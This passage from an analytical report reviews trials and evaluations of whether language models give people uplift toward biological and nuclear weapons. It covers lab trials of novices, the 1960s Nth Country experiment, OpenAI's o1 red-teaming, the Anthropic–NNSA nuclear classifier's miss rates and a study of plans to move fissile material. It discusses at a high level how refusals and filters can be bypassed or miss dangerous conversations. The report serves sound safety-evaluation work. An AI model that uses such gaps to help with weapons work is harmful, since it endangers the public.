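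The trial also had one planned halfway milestone for each task. For virus production, 13% of each arm reached it. More people in the treatment arm met the task's final criterion (18%) than its milestone, because the two relied on different measurements and the researchers had relaxed the final threshold. Trial designers should use pilot data to check that a partial outcome is easier to reach than the full one.

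Despite these faults, the step counts are useful because they suggest that models helped more people start the work and get somewhat further. The nine complete successes alone could not have shown this.

### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a much smaller trial at Los Alamos, published in December 2025. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a common three-day exercise with harmless bacteria. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Each could make two attempts.

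Three of the five people with the model finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. By the end of the second attempt, four people with the model and three without it had finished. Staff also stepped in whenever someone was stuck, which would have helped whichever group was struggling more.

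The researchers tested the finished samples with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies molecules by their mass, and found the intended protein in three samples from the treatment arm and two from the control arm. One person in each arm had passed every daily check without making the protein. The daily checks mostly recorded whether bacteria had grown overnight, and bacteria can grow well without making the right protein. A trial that scored only the steps would have counted both people as successes, and a nuclear trial could score only the steps.

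Romero-Severson and colleagues draw a stronger lesson from their experience than seems justified. They argue that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies", because people vary too much and outcomes are too hard to measure, and that researchers should aim for rich descriptions of how people use the model. Their observations were informative. Hong and colleagues, however, randomized 153 people and measured outcomes objectively while still logging what participants typed and searched for. Description can explain how a model helps or misleads people, but a government that wants to know how many more people could do the work with a model's help still needs a numerical comparison.

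### What the UK institute has reported

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has also studied novices in the laboratory but has published only a very short account. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that novices in internal studies could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks when they had a model, and that those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed.

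AISI's statement conflicts less with the Active Site result than it seems to, because novices at Active Site succeeded both with and without models. AISI does not report a control arm's success rate, the number of participants or the tasks they attempted, so its statement does not establish any uplift. AISI says it hopes to release more of these results.

The same report does give a controlled result for written work. Non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure compared with people who had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI carried out a few model-written procedures in a laboratory to check its scoring, but the non-experts did not carry out the procedures they wrote, so this finding belongs with the written trials.

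### Why good test scores did not become good laboratory work

By mid-2025, models were beating specialists on written troubleshooting questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with models also did far better than those without. These advantages did not fully carry over to laboratory work, and researchers disagree about why.

The pattern across tasks in the Active Site trial is a poor fit for the usual explanation, which is that the work depends on tacit knowledge that a text conversation conveys poorly. Some evidence does support that explanation, since participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. But cell culture was expected to depend heavily on skills learned from a mentor, and more than half of the control arm managed it without one. Models also gave the clearest benefit there. They were least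 useful in cloning, which involves a good deal of work that a model should handle well, such as analysing sequences and choosing materials.

The models' mistakes explain the cloning result better. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave participants incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the participants' conversations with the models and similarly concluded that the models frequently gave wrong advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Their reanalysis is not entirely independent, because it comes from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which both helped with the original trial.

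Participants who had models seem to have noticed the models' mistakes. Between the second and eighth weeks, they became less convinced that the models were helping, while participants without models became more convinced that a model would have helped. Written benchmarks also measure wrong answers, but mistakes have far greater consequences in a laboratory.

Participants may have used the models badly. Two in five never uploaded a photograph, although a picture is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong with an experiment. Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of words that models process). If poor use were the main problem, one might expect heavier users to have done better, but Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that they did. Neither the amount of text per session nor the number of images predicted success in cell culture.

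That finding is weaker than it appears. For each standard deviation of extra use, the odds of success were 1.39 times as high, but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so a substantial benefit is still possible. The researchers could test this only on cell culture, because too few people succeeded at anything harder. They also didn't assign people to heavy or light use. People whose cells keep dying will ask a lot of questions, which makes heavy use look unhelpful. Keenness can make heavy use look helpful, because keen people will work harder as well as ask more questions, and this may fully explain AISI's opposite finding. Amount of use is also a crude measure of skill, since one good question can help more than fifty vague ones. A better test would randomly give some participants much more than four hours of training.

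People who scored one standard deviation higher on a general reasoning test had nearly twice the odds of succeeding at cell culture. Earlier laboratory experience made no visible difference, though everyone in the trial had very little. The test result agrees with RAND's impression that who is on a team may matter more than whether the team has a model.

Participants may also have run out of time. They could not begin virus production until they had succeeded at cell culture. Half the control arm had done so after about 45 days, which left roughly eight days for the next task. Half the treatment arm had done so after 31 days, which left about three weeks. The eight-week deadline could therefore have hidden a benefit by ending the trial before participants with a head start could finish the later work. It could also have created an apparent benefit if models only make people faster. In that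 case, the control arm would catch up with enough time, and a patient attacker would gain little. Only a longer trial could distinguish between these possibilities.

More than one of these explanations may be true, and the evidence does not establish exactly how much each contributed. Wrong advice seems the best-supported explanation because it accounts for the difference between cloning and cell culture. Lack of time probably held back both arms. Tacit knowledge must matter to some extent, but the trial provides less evidence that it is an impassable barrier than people on either side of the debate might have expected.

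### How long the results stay useful

The trial's findings are only as current as the models it tested. Righetti counted four frontier models launched while it was running. Participants got GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the last session, so neither can have had much influence on the results. The results were published six months after the trial ended. As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

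How far the old results still apply depends on why the models failed to help. A better chatbot would change little if the main obstacle was novices' poor manual skill, but if it was bad advice, the results will soon be outdated, and some evidence suggests they already are. Rodriguez and colleagues include a chart showing that the accuracy of advice rose from mid-2025 to 2026, and an example in which the older model picks the wrong materials and method while a 2026 model picks the right ones. More accurate advice does not guarantee more successes, because a novice still has to ask for it and carry it out, but it removes the obstacle that best explains the failures in cloning.

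Less dramatic evidence from late 2026 comes from *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which gave AI agents the records of real laboratory projects up to a point where the scientists had to choose their next step. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the knowledge. An expert could supply that hint, but a novice probably could not. The study used only 20 tasks, from drug discovery and genomics, and had no human participants, so it offers some evidence about elicitation but does not estimate uplift.

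Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which similarly found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. Developers have also begun to change their tests. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data, partly because benchmarks built from the tidy images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of real work.

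So a novice would probably get more help from a late-2026 model than from a mid-2025 one, but how much more is unknown. The pooled estimate's upper limit of 2.62 applied to the models of the time, not to current ones. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. The control arm's success rates should stay valid longer, because people without a model do not improve when a new one comes out.

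The obvious remedy is to repeat the trial, but AISI describes human uplift studies as slow and expensive, though it also calls them the gold standard for measuring how helpful a model is. In his essay for METR, Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker benchmark tests that developers run on each new model. He suggests that if evidence were needed constantly, a trial could keep recruiting new participants as models appear. Romero-Severson and colleagues would instead use one or more large trials to find the exact points where people and models fail together, and build benchmarks around those points for researchers to run on any later model. This would be much cheaper, but the benchmarks would preserve the questions people asked in the year of the trial, and how people use these tools is changing too.

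Righetti's schedule also depends on the developer being able to tighten a model's safeguards after release. If a trial in March finds that a model released in January helps novices more than expected, the developer can do this if it runs the model on its own computers. It can't if anyone may download the model's files, so trials of those models would have to come before release.

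## The Nth Country Experiment as a nuclear precedent

From May 1964 to April 1967, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, ran the Nth Country Experiment to find out how far trained people could get with a nuclear weapon design using only open literature. It gave the task to a few physicists who had just finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons. The experiment is probably the closest existing equivalent to the control arm of a nuclear uplift trial, though it was not designed as one.

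### The question and the team

American analysts at the time spoke of an "Nth country problem" because nobody knew how many countries would follow the first four nuclear powers. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, links the experiment to this concern but notes that officials' reasons for sponsoring it still need research. The laboratory belonged to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, not the Pentagon, which Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) credits with the experiment. Burr (2003) corrected a similar mistake by a newspaper in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*.

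*Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) reprints the rules that the physicists received at the start. The experiment was meant to find out whether a few well-trained people could design a "credible nuclear explosive" with modest effort and no contact with classified information. The design had to have a "militarily significant yield" (the energy of the explosion). The physicists received no figure for the yield, only the guidance that a small number of the weapons should give a small nation a significant effect on its foreign relations.

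David Dobson and David Pipkorn began work on the experiment in May 1964, nominally half time, alongside their own research. Robert Selden, an Army officer on assignment to the laboratory, joined full time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. All three had received their doctorates in 1964 for experiments in atomic, solid-state and low-temperature physics. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, and Selden had taken only one, which lasted a semester. The laboratory seems to have wanted people with little experience in the field. At his interview, Selden mentioned everything he could think of about nuclear physics, and he found it strange that the interviewer did not mind how little it was.

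The work took about three person-years over two and a half years. In *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*, Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969) attribute almost half of that effort to the final report and other documentation. The design may therefore have taken less than two person-years, although the physicists found that writing things down improved their understanding.

The participants had a complete early design by December 1965 and could have submitted it then, because the rules let them choose when to submit. They carried on because they thought a better version was only a month or two away, but it took most of another year. They later wrote that they would have submitted a design based on their earlier understanding if they had known how long the rest would take.

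### Help by written request

The physicists could use any unclassified material they found, and the laboratory offered them secretarial help, literature searches and computing. A committee of laboratory staff oversaw the work and played the part of the imaginary country's technicians. To get an experiment or calculation done, the physicists had to describe the problem in writing, set out its conditions and specify the result they needed. Staff worked out the answer using only information and techniques from the open literature, then replied in writing. They gave the physicists the results of calculations but not the computer programs. Some experiments took place only on paper, with staff supplying the result a real test would have given.

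The laboratory tried hard to keep the physicists from getting any other help. It isolated them from the rest of the staff, since even "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" could reveal whether they were on the right track. Support staff answered only the questions they were asked. Frank compared them to a New Englander who, when a tourist asks whether a road goes to Boston, says yes without mentioning that the tourist is driving the wrong way.

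Before the test of their design, Dobson and Selden listed every building they had entered and every possible leak they could remember, including an odd paperweight on a colleague's desk. They noticed that a casual remark could be informative only because the speaker knew about weapons. They dismissed as minor the leaks that are legible in the declassified report, but government reviewers have blacked out others.

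Isolation also slowed the work. In the first year and a half, the physicists didn't want to look "more foolish than necessary", so they postponed some requests and never made others. Frank thought they also missed the feedback that comes from explaining and defending their ideas to colleagues.

### How the laboratory judged the design

Laboratory staff calculated how the device would perform instead of building it, and told the physicists to treat the answer as a real test result. The committee then gave the physicists a small party with a "Welcome to the Club" cake.

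Two of the laboratory's weapons physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, wrote a critique for the summary report. Their calculations, which used programs the team never had, disagreed with two of the team's figures, but the legible text does not show by how much. They also thought the team's confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted.

The Department of Energy partly declassified the summary report in 1995. Its reviewers removed the bibliography, most of the design and the specific conclusions about whether the design was workable. The 1969 report, which the National Security Archive posted in 2025, is more heavily redacted. The Archive has appealed the redactions, partly because the reviewers may have withheld facts that the department had already released.

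*Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (Wellerstein, 2012) made the best case against treating the experiment as a success. Wellerstein found no evidence in the summary report that anyone except the designers expected the weapon to work as planned. He thought the hard part was gaining confidence in a design, because the established nuclear powers learned to trust their calculations through thousands of test explosions. He suspected that the yield would have been a few kilotons at most, "if anything", but called this a hunch.

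The 1969 report weakens Wellerstein's case, which he made before its release. Frank, who had designed weapons at Livermore for years, told audiences with security clearances that two facts about the experiment were unclassified: it had used only unclassified sources, and it had succeeded. This is a direct statement of success from the laboratory's side, but Frank did not define success, and no one had ever put a number on the requirement for a militarily significant yield.

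The most specific but least reliable evidence comes from interviews Dobson gave more than three decades later. He recalled Frank telling the designers, after their last briefing at Livermore, that the explosion would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". Wellerstein objects that the phrase means almost nothing without the units. The timing is also puzzling because, according to the laboratory's reports, it gave the designers their test results in April 1967, over a year before that briefing. Those results may have been incomplete, or Dobson may have misremembered the order of events.

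Frank's verdict and the critique can both be right, because a weapon that fell well short of its designers' prediction could still have met the vague requirement they were given. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) describes Eby and Germain as having little confidence in the experiment's success, but in the legible text their complaint is narrower: they doubt the team's prediction. By contrast, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* introduces Stober's *No Experience Necessary* (2003) with the claim that three postdocs with no nuclear knowledge could design a "working" bomb. The evidence supports a middle view, that the laboratory's experts accepted the design as credible but thought its designers were too sure of the details.

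### The experiment as a control arm

The Livermore physicists worked from open sources and experts judged what they produced, as in the control arm of a modern written trial. Their managers also kept better records than many later researchers, since the notebooks and written requests preserved most of what the team asked and learned.

The Nth Country Experiment had only one team, so it had no randomization and no comparison group. The judges knew whose work they were reading and had no numerical threshold to apply. The three participants knew little about weapons, but they had physics doctorates, so they were not novices as the biology trials use the term.

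A less obvious difference from an ordinary control group is that the Livermore team had the laboratory's help. A control participant who makes a bad estimate has to discover the mistake alone, whereas the team could send a well-posed problem to senior staff at a weapons laboratory and get back a reliable result. The staff used only open techniques, but they knew how to apply them. A language model that performs calculations on request offers something similar, though less dependable, so the team had some of the help that only the treatment arm would get in a modern trial.

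Despite those differences, the experiment suggests that a nuclear trial of similar people may run into a ceiling effect, as the Los Alamos biology pilot nearly did. If physicists with a library and enough time can already produce a design that experts accept, they may have little room to improve with a model's help, and a finding of no uplift would be little evidence about the model.

A team like this one would probably need less than three person-years if it simply wanted to finish. The physicists saw two broad approaches and picked the harder one, partly because they found it more interesting. They wrote that they could have submitted a design of the other kind much sooner. Eby and Germain remarked that a real government might care more about quick results than about an appealing problem. A trial's instructions therefore need to state the goal precisely, since able participants may otherwise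 pursue the version of the task they enjoy most.

### How far the inference holds

A single success proves that one team could do the task, but it is compatible with almost any success rate above about 3%. Other known cases don't help much. Wellerstein mentions "homemade" designs by John Aristotle Phillips and Dimitri Rotow in the 1970s, which met the same criticism that nobody could be confident they would work. People who try this and fail rarely become famous, so a list of known attempts will overrepresent successes. Estimating the rate would require repeating the experiment with many teams. The Livermore result is a reason to check for a ceiling effect in a small pilot before paying for a full trial.

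The physicists' ability limits the inference further. When an audience member asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. The laboratory hired selectively, especially for postdoctoral posts, and looked for people who had shown they could do independent research. He put all three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. A government or a well-funded trial could recruit similar people, so the result remains relevant to trials of experts. It provides almost no evidence about undergraduates or people with degrees in other subjects, whom a model could help far more.

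The length of the experiment may matter even more than the ability of the team. Three person-years is between 5,000 and 6,000 hours. The teams in RAND's biology exercise had at most 240 hours each, and participants in Anthropic's planning trials had up to two days. Even if half of the Livermore effort went into documentation, the team spent more than ten times as long on the task as a RAND team could. Physicists of equal ability might produce very little in two days, which would give the trial a floor effect instead of a ceiling effect. But six decades of further publications and much better computers have probably shortened the work. Selden thought that the internet could put a terrorist group "in the right ballpark". Nobody has measured how much time these changes save, so a trial designer can't convert three person-years in the 1960s into an equivalent time limit today.

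Some critics object that a credible design is not a working weapon. Under the experiment's rules, the physicists did not have to work out how to make the nuclear material, and they were to assume that any material could be made into any shape. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that weapons development depends heavily on tacit knowledge. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists further requirements, including chemists, processing plants, and institutions able to manage a large construction project. In the 1968 briefing, Frank told his audiences that most technical people would consider understanding much harder to pass on than blueprints.

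This objection is correct, and it rules out the popular conclusion that the experiment showed nuclear weapons are easy to make. It does little to weaken the inference about a control arm, because a modern trial would also stop at written work. If anything, it makes a trial harder to design, because skilled physicists in both arms could score near the maximum on paper, and their scores would not reflect the practical obstacles to building a weapon.

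A model might still help physicists who would succeed without it. The Livermore team lost time because its members were embarrassed to ask basic questions, and they came to see finding the right questions as a major part of the problem. People can ask a model basic questions without feeling foolish in front of senior colleagues, and it can challenge their reasoning at any hour, although its challenges may be wrong. The physicists were also more confident in their predicted yield than the laboratory's experts thought was justified. A model might have corrected that overconfidence or made it worse by agreeing with them. A trial that recorded only whether each team submitted a credible design would miss these effects. The Livermore records suggest that, with experts, it would be more informative to measure how long they take to reach a given standard and how well their confidence matches their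 accuracy.

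## How language models have been tested on nuclear questions

The Livermore physicists worked without a language model, and nobody seems to have published a trial that gives one to people like them. Brief searches of the web and preprint servers on 4 December 2026 turned up no trial, randomized or not, of whether a model makes people better at weapon design. The closest is the study by Gupta and colleagues, which had a control group but dealt with acquiring and moving fissile material. Governments may have run trials in secret.

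Most tests of language models on nuclear questions have used methods other than uplift trials. Developers have run benchmarks on nuclear subjects, asked nuclear specialists to red-team the models, and checked how well filter programs pick out dangerous conversations.

None of these tests had a comparison group working without the model, so they can't measure uplift. Expert probing and knowledge tests can still help decide whether a trial is worth running, because a model that knows little about a subject is unlikely to help people with it.

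### OpenAI's tests of o1

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes expert probing and knowledge tests. The model is long out of date, but the methods are still worth studying.

A senior member of OpenAI's national security team recruited nine specialists in nuclear and radiological threats. A radiological weapon spreads radiation without a nuclear explosion. The specialists learned OpenAI's four risk levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical) and took a 20-question quiz on them. They then talked with a version of o1 that had no refusal training and judged whether it could help someone create a weapon.

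Of the 42 conversations, 32 were finally rated Low and 10 Medium. Experts had first rated four of the conversations High, but additional reviewers lowered those ratings. OpenAI asked for extra reviews only when the first rating was High or above, so the procedure could correct false alarms but could not catch a conversation that the first expert wrongly rated Low. Sending a random sample of the Low conversations to a second expert would have shown how often the experts disagreed.

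The ratings also depend on a guess about uplift, because nobody in the exercise attempted a task with or without the model. An expert who reads a good answer has to imagine how much of it a less knowledgeable person could have found without the model.

Despite the ten Medium ratings, OpenAI rated o1 Low overall because the finished model refused all the prompts rated Medium or High. The overall rating therefore applies to o1 when its refusals work. Anyone who bypassed them would have had a model closer to the one the experts saw.

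For the knowledge tests, Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT, wrote two sets of multiple-choice questions. One had 222 questions on nuclear engineering, mostly on topics relevant to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The other had 87 harder questions that required expert or tacit knowledge, calculation, or connections between fields. The finished o1 model answered 70% of the harder set correctly.

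With only 87 questions, the margin of error on that score is about 10 percentage points either way. A bigger problem is that OpenAI compared the nuclear scores only with those of its other models, so a nuclear engineer might have scored well above 70% or well below it. For one of its biology tests of tacit knowledge, by contrast, OpenAI reported that the median expert scored 57% and that experts reaching a consensus scored 80%.

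On the harder set, o1 scored about the same with refusal training as without it. The training evidently left the knowledge in place, even though the finished model refused the experts' dangerous prompts. A model can thus score high on a knowledge test but refuse most users, and a good result on a refusal test doesn't mean the model has little knowledge.

OpenAI concluded that the finished model could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon, but acknowledged that its testing was limited. It had used no classified information or Restricted Data, so it could not properly assess some steps of weapons development. It said a comprehensive evaluation would need the US Department of Energy. Unclassified questions also cover the part of the subject where a search engine is most likely to have the answer, so a trial that used only those questions might find little uplift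 even if the model helped a good deal with other parts.

### Nuclear risk in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* put nuclear threats in one tracked category with chemical, biological and radiological ones, and the company rated each tracked category from Low to Critical. In April 2025, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI made nuclear and radiological risk a "Research Category", meaning a capability that could cause severe harm but did not yet meet the criteria for tracking. The company said it was working on threat models (accounts of who might do harm and how) and better tests.

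Moving the category is consistent with what OpenAI had written about o1, that working without classified information limited the company's ability to assess certain steps. The move did not amount to a finding that models are no help with nuclear weapons. It does mean that later OpenAI models may not have gone through the same nuclear tests. In May 2026, the company again listed nuclear risk with the other three in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules.

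*Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) argues that physical barriers and mature security already reduce the danger AI poses to nuclear materials and facilities, which is one argument for giving nuclear risk less attention. If that is right, a given amount of uplift would do less harm in the nuclear domain than in biology, but that would not show the uplift itself is small.

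### Testing in a classified setting

Anthropic dealt with the secrecy problem by taking its model to people with clearances at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after American nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, the NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment in April 2024 and later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in such a setting before.

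Testers in a classified setting can check a model's answers against secret facts, which OpenAI could not do for o1. This largely solves the problem of ground truth but makes the results much harder to publish, and Anthropic did not disclose what the testers found. The NNSA later helped to build a filter, but this is weak evidence that it saw something worrying, because an agency responsible for nuclear weapons could easily want a filter as a precaution. Red-teaming by testers with clearances is also not an uplift trial, because they can confirm that an answer is correct without knowing how much it would help somebody who otherwise had only the internet.

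A developer that relies on one agency for its nuclear tests can also lose them for political reasons unrelated to nuclear risk. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported in March that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over its military uses. The Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company and all its uses of the technology. It is unclear whether the nuclear testing continued.

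Other government work with language models provides less nuclear evidence than it might appear to. When the US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart tested o1, the US institute had help from two cyber security agencies on its cyber tests and from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security on its biology tests, according to NIST, the American standards agency. NIST does not name the NNSA among the agencies that helped. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* describes an arrangement for the laboratories to use OpenAI's models for research, including work on nuclear security. OpenAI staff with clearances were to review some of those uses and advise on safety. The arrangement is for the laboratories' own work and does not compare what people can do with and without a model.

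### What the 94.8% measures

After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency kept the list's level of secrecy low enough for Anthropic's staff to read it. The company used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

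Anthropic and the NNSA tested the classifier on synthetic prompts rather than real conversations, because Anthropic had to protect its users' data and the NNSA had to protect its secrets. Anthropic generated the prompts from examples that the agency supplied, and the agency checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. Anthropic reports that the classifier flagged 94.8% of the concerning prompts and none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

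The classifier's only errors were the 5.2% of concerning prompts it missed, which made up 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts were concerning (3.8 / 5.2). According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, there were more than 300 prompts. If the published percentages come from a set of about that size, roughly 80 prompts were harmless. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts could still wrongly flag almost 4% of harmless prompts in general.

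Even a low false-positive rate matters, because most real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 such conversations, 100 might be concerning. A classifier that catches 94.8% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise about 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

Anthropic found false alarms when it tried the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic. Some came from people discussing events in the Middle East, and a second system that summarises flagged conversations together identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. That is encouraging, but their prompts were deliberately worrying. The synthetic test was probably also easier than real use, because Anthropic had improved the classifier over repeated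 rounds of similar prompts.

Even a perfect score would not measure how much a person gains from the model. The classifier judges whether a conversation is concerning, not whether the model's answer is correct, whether the user understands it or whether the user could have found it in a library. It might catch the same share of concerning prompts for a model that can only repeat textbook facts as for one that can find mistakes in a physicist's calculations, although the second model would be far more useful to a physicist.

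The 94.8% figure also does not measure how much of any uplift the classifier removes, because the conversations it misses might be the least useful or the most useful. To measure that, researchers would need a trial with three arms: people with only the internet, people with the unfiltered model, and people with the filtered model. The results would show how much the model helps and how much of that help the filter removes.

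### Can a model give away secrets it never learned?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, doubts that this kind of testing shows much. She argues that a model never trained on nuclear secrets cannot reveal any. If government experts question such a model and get nothing dangerous out of it, the result does not show that they asked the right questions or that the safeguards work, because the model may have contained nothing dangerous to begin with.

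She is right about that inference. A model would reveal nothing sensitive if its safeguards were excellent, but also if they were useless and it had no sensitive information to reveal. To tell which is the case, the testers would have to question a version without safeguards, as OpenAI's experts did.

The objection is much weaker as an argument that models cannot help with nuclear weapons at all. The usual reply is that combining public material can itself be useful. The Livermore physicists worked only from open sources, and a model could shorten work like theirs without containing any classified information. Gupta and colleagues describe a similar danger for CBRN weapons generally, which is that a non-expert would need less time, skill or judgment to turn scattered information into a plan.

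This reply makes uplift plausible but does not show that it exists. A model can also combine public material badly, and open sources on a secret subject contain errors that a novice would not notice. The ten Medium ratings for o1 slightly support the reply, since experts thought the model gave some help, but nobody checked those conversations against classified information.

An uplift trial could settle much of the disagreement because it does not require a model trained on secrets. If both groups have access to the same public literature and the group with the model does better, the model has helped by explaining or combining what was already available. If the groups do equally well on a test sensitive enough to find a difference, the result would support Khlaaf's scepticism in a way that red-teaming cannot.

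### One label for four kinds of weapon

Some reports on "CBRN" testing contain no nuclear test. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes a CBRN expert review that used 120 prompts, all of them biological. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta ran a controlled trial with help from specialists in all CBRN weapons, but the teams planned only biological or chemical attacks. The trial found no significant uplift, but that result isn't evidence about nuclear questions.

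*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) examines which choices models tend to favor in scenarios about escalation, proliferation and arms control. The word "nuclear" in its title can mislead too, because these choices don't show whether a model knows weapons physics or could teach it.

### The controlled study of acquiring and moving material

Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran a trial with human participants that included a nuclear part. In that part, 44 people planned without a language model, 46 planned with one from the start, and 45 planned without one on one day and revised their plans with one on the next. Participants needed no nuclear training and could have taken at most two courses in nuclear science. The researchers reasoned that an introductory course teaches little about weapons design and that no ordinary degree covers smuggling.

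A table in the paper lists the study as a randomized trial, but in describing their method the researchers say only that they tried to balance the groups by experience with language models. It is therefore safer to treat the study as controlled but not randomized.

The nuclear results did not meet the researchers' demanding standard for "material" uplift. On at least one measure, the difference had to be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and equal to at least a tenth of the scale. It also had to appear both in plans written from scratch with the model and in plans revised with it.

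For plans written from scratch, the study compared 46 people who had a model with 89 who did not. Before any correction for multiple comparisons, a two-sided test on groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about half a standard deviation. The correction makes smaller effects even harder to detect. The nuclear result is therefore decent evidence against a large benefit, but it does not rule out a moderate one. The method could detect some uplift, since the same study reported it for radiological plans.

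In the same study, experts rated 26% of the nuclear plans made with the model as expert level or better. But the researchers reported this measure only for work done with the model, so we can't know how many control plans would have earned the same rating. If a similar share would have, the model added nothing on this measure. The researchers recommended investigating why the model helped people reach expert level in the nuclear part, but the study can't establish whether it did.

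The experts also estimated how likely each plan was to succeed. For the nuclear plans made with the model, technical experts put the average chance of delivering the material at 8%. Operational experts, who had backgrounds in areas such as terrorism research, intelligence or policing, put it at 14%. The researchers compared the lower figure with a threshold of 17%, which they took from records of 23 known thefts or illicit transfers of high-threat nuclear material. The authorities recovered the material in 19 of those cases, and the other 4 make up the 17%.

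The threshold rests on only four cases, and the records omit thefts that nobody noticed, so the true success rate may be higher. More importantly, the threshold compares plans with historical cases rather than with the control group. A model could raise the chance of success from 2% to 8%, a large uplift, and still fall below the threshold. It could also exceed the threshold without helping, if people did equally well on their own.

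Gupta and colleagues do not name the model, but it was probably Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by the same consultancy with nearly 800 participants and the same pattern of results. The paper's automated tests for CBRN risk covered only biology and chemistry, so its conclusion about nuclear risk depends on the human study. Amazon added safeguards in response to the radiological finding, but took the low nuclear, chemical and biological results as confirmation that its existing safety systems worked. That conclusion has the flaw Khlaaf points out, because participants may have gained little from a model that could not have helped them much even without safeguards. To find out, Amazon would have needed to give some participants the same model with its safeguards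 removed.

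## Choosing an outcome when fissile material is out of reach

Gupta and colleagues had to rely on experts' estimates because nobody could carry out the nuclear plans their participants wrote. Anyone designing another nuclear trial will have the same problem, and will need a task that is safe to set, possible to score, and still relevant to the ability people fear. No available task does well on all three, and the best choice depends on whether the main obstacle to a weapon is material, expertise or time.

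### Why there is no harmless stand-in

Biologists can use a stand-in because the dangerous part of the work can be separated from the difficult part. Working with the harmless virus in the Active Site trial required many of the skills needed for a harmful one. With a nuclear device, the chain reaction is both the danger and the result that a test would have to measure. A substitute material that could not sustain the reaction would make the device safe, but it would also make it impossible to test whether the device worked.

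Weapons laboratories partly get round this with computer simulations, which designers call codes. In principle, a laboratory could run participants' designs through a code, much as Livermore's staff calculated how their three physicists' device would perform. But the codes' credibility depends on past explosions. Dennis cites research that 10 to 30% of American nuclear tests served to check the codes' predictions rather than to try out a particular weapon. The designers interviewed by Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, insisted that the codes did not remove the need for human judgement. Telling participants how well their designs performed would also be unsafe, because it would help them to design a weapon.

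A nuclear trial therefore has to stop at written work, so it loses the feedback that practical work gives participants as well as the final measurement. People doing practical work find out that they have made a mistake when something fails, and they can try again. A mistake on paper may go unnoticed until a grader reads it, and the grader may miss it too.

A written test could exaggerate uplift by giving participants credit for advice they could not have followed. It could also understate uplift, because a model may be most useful when something has gone wrong and the user needs to work out why. It is hard to know which effect is larger, so the test result is not a reliable upper limit on what a model could contribute.

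### The case that material is the bottleneck

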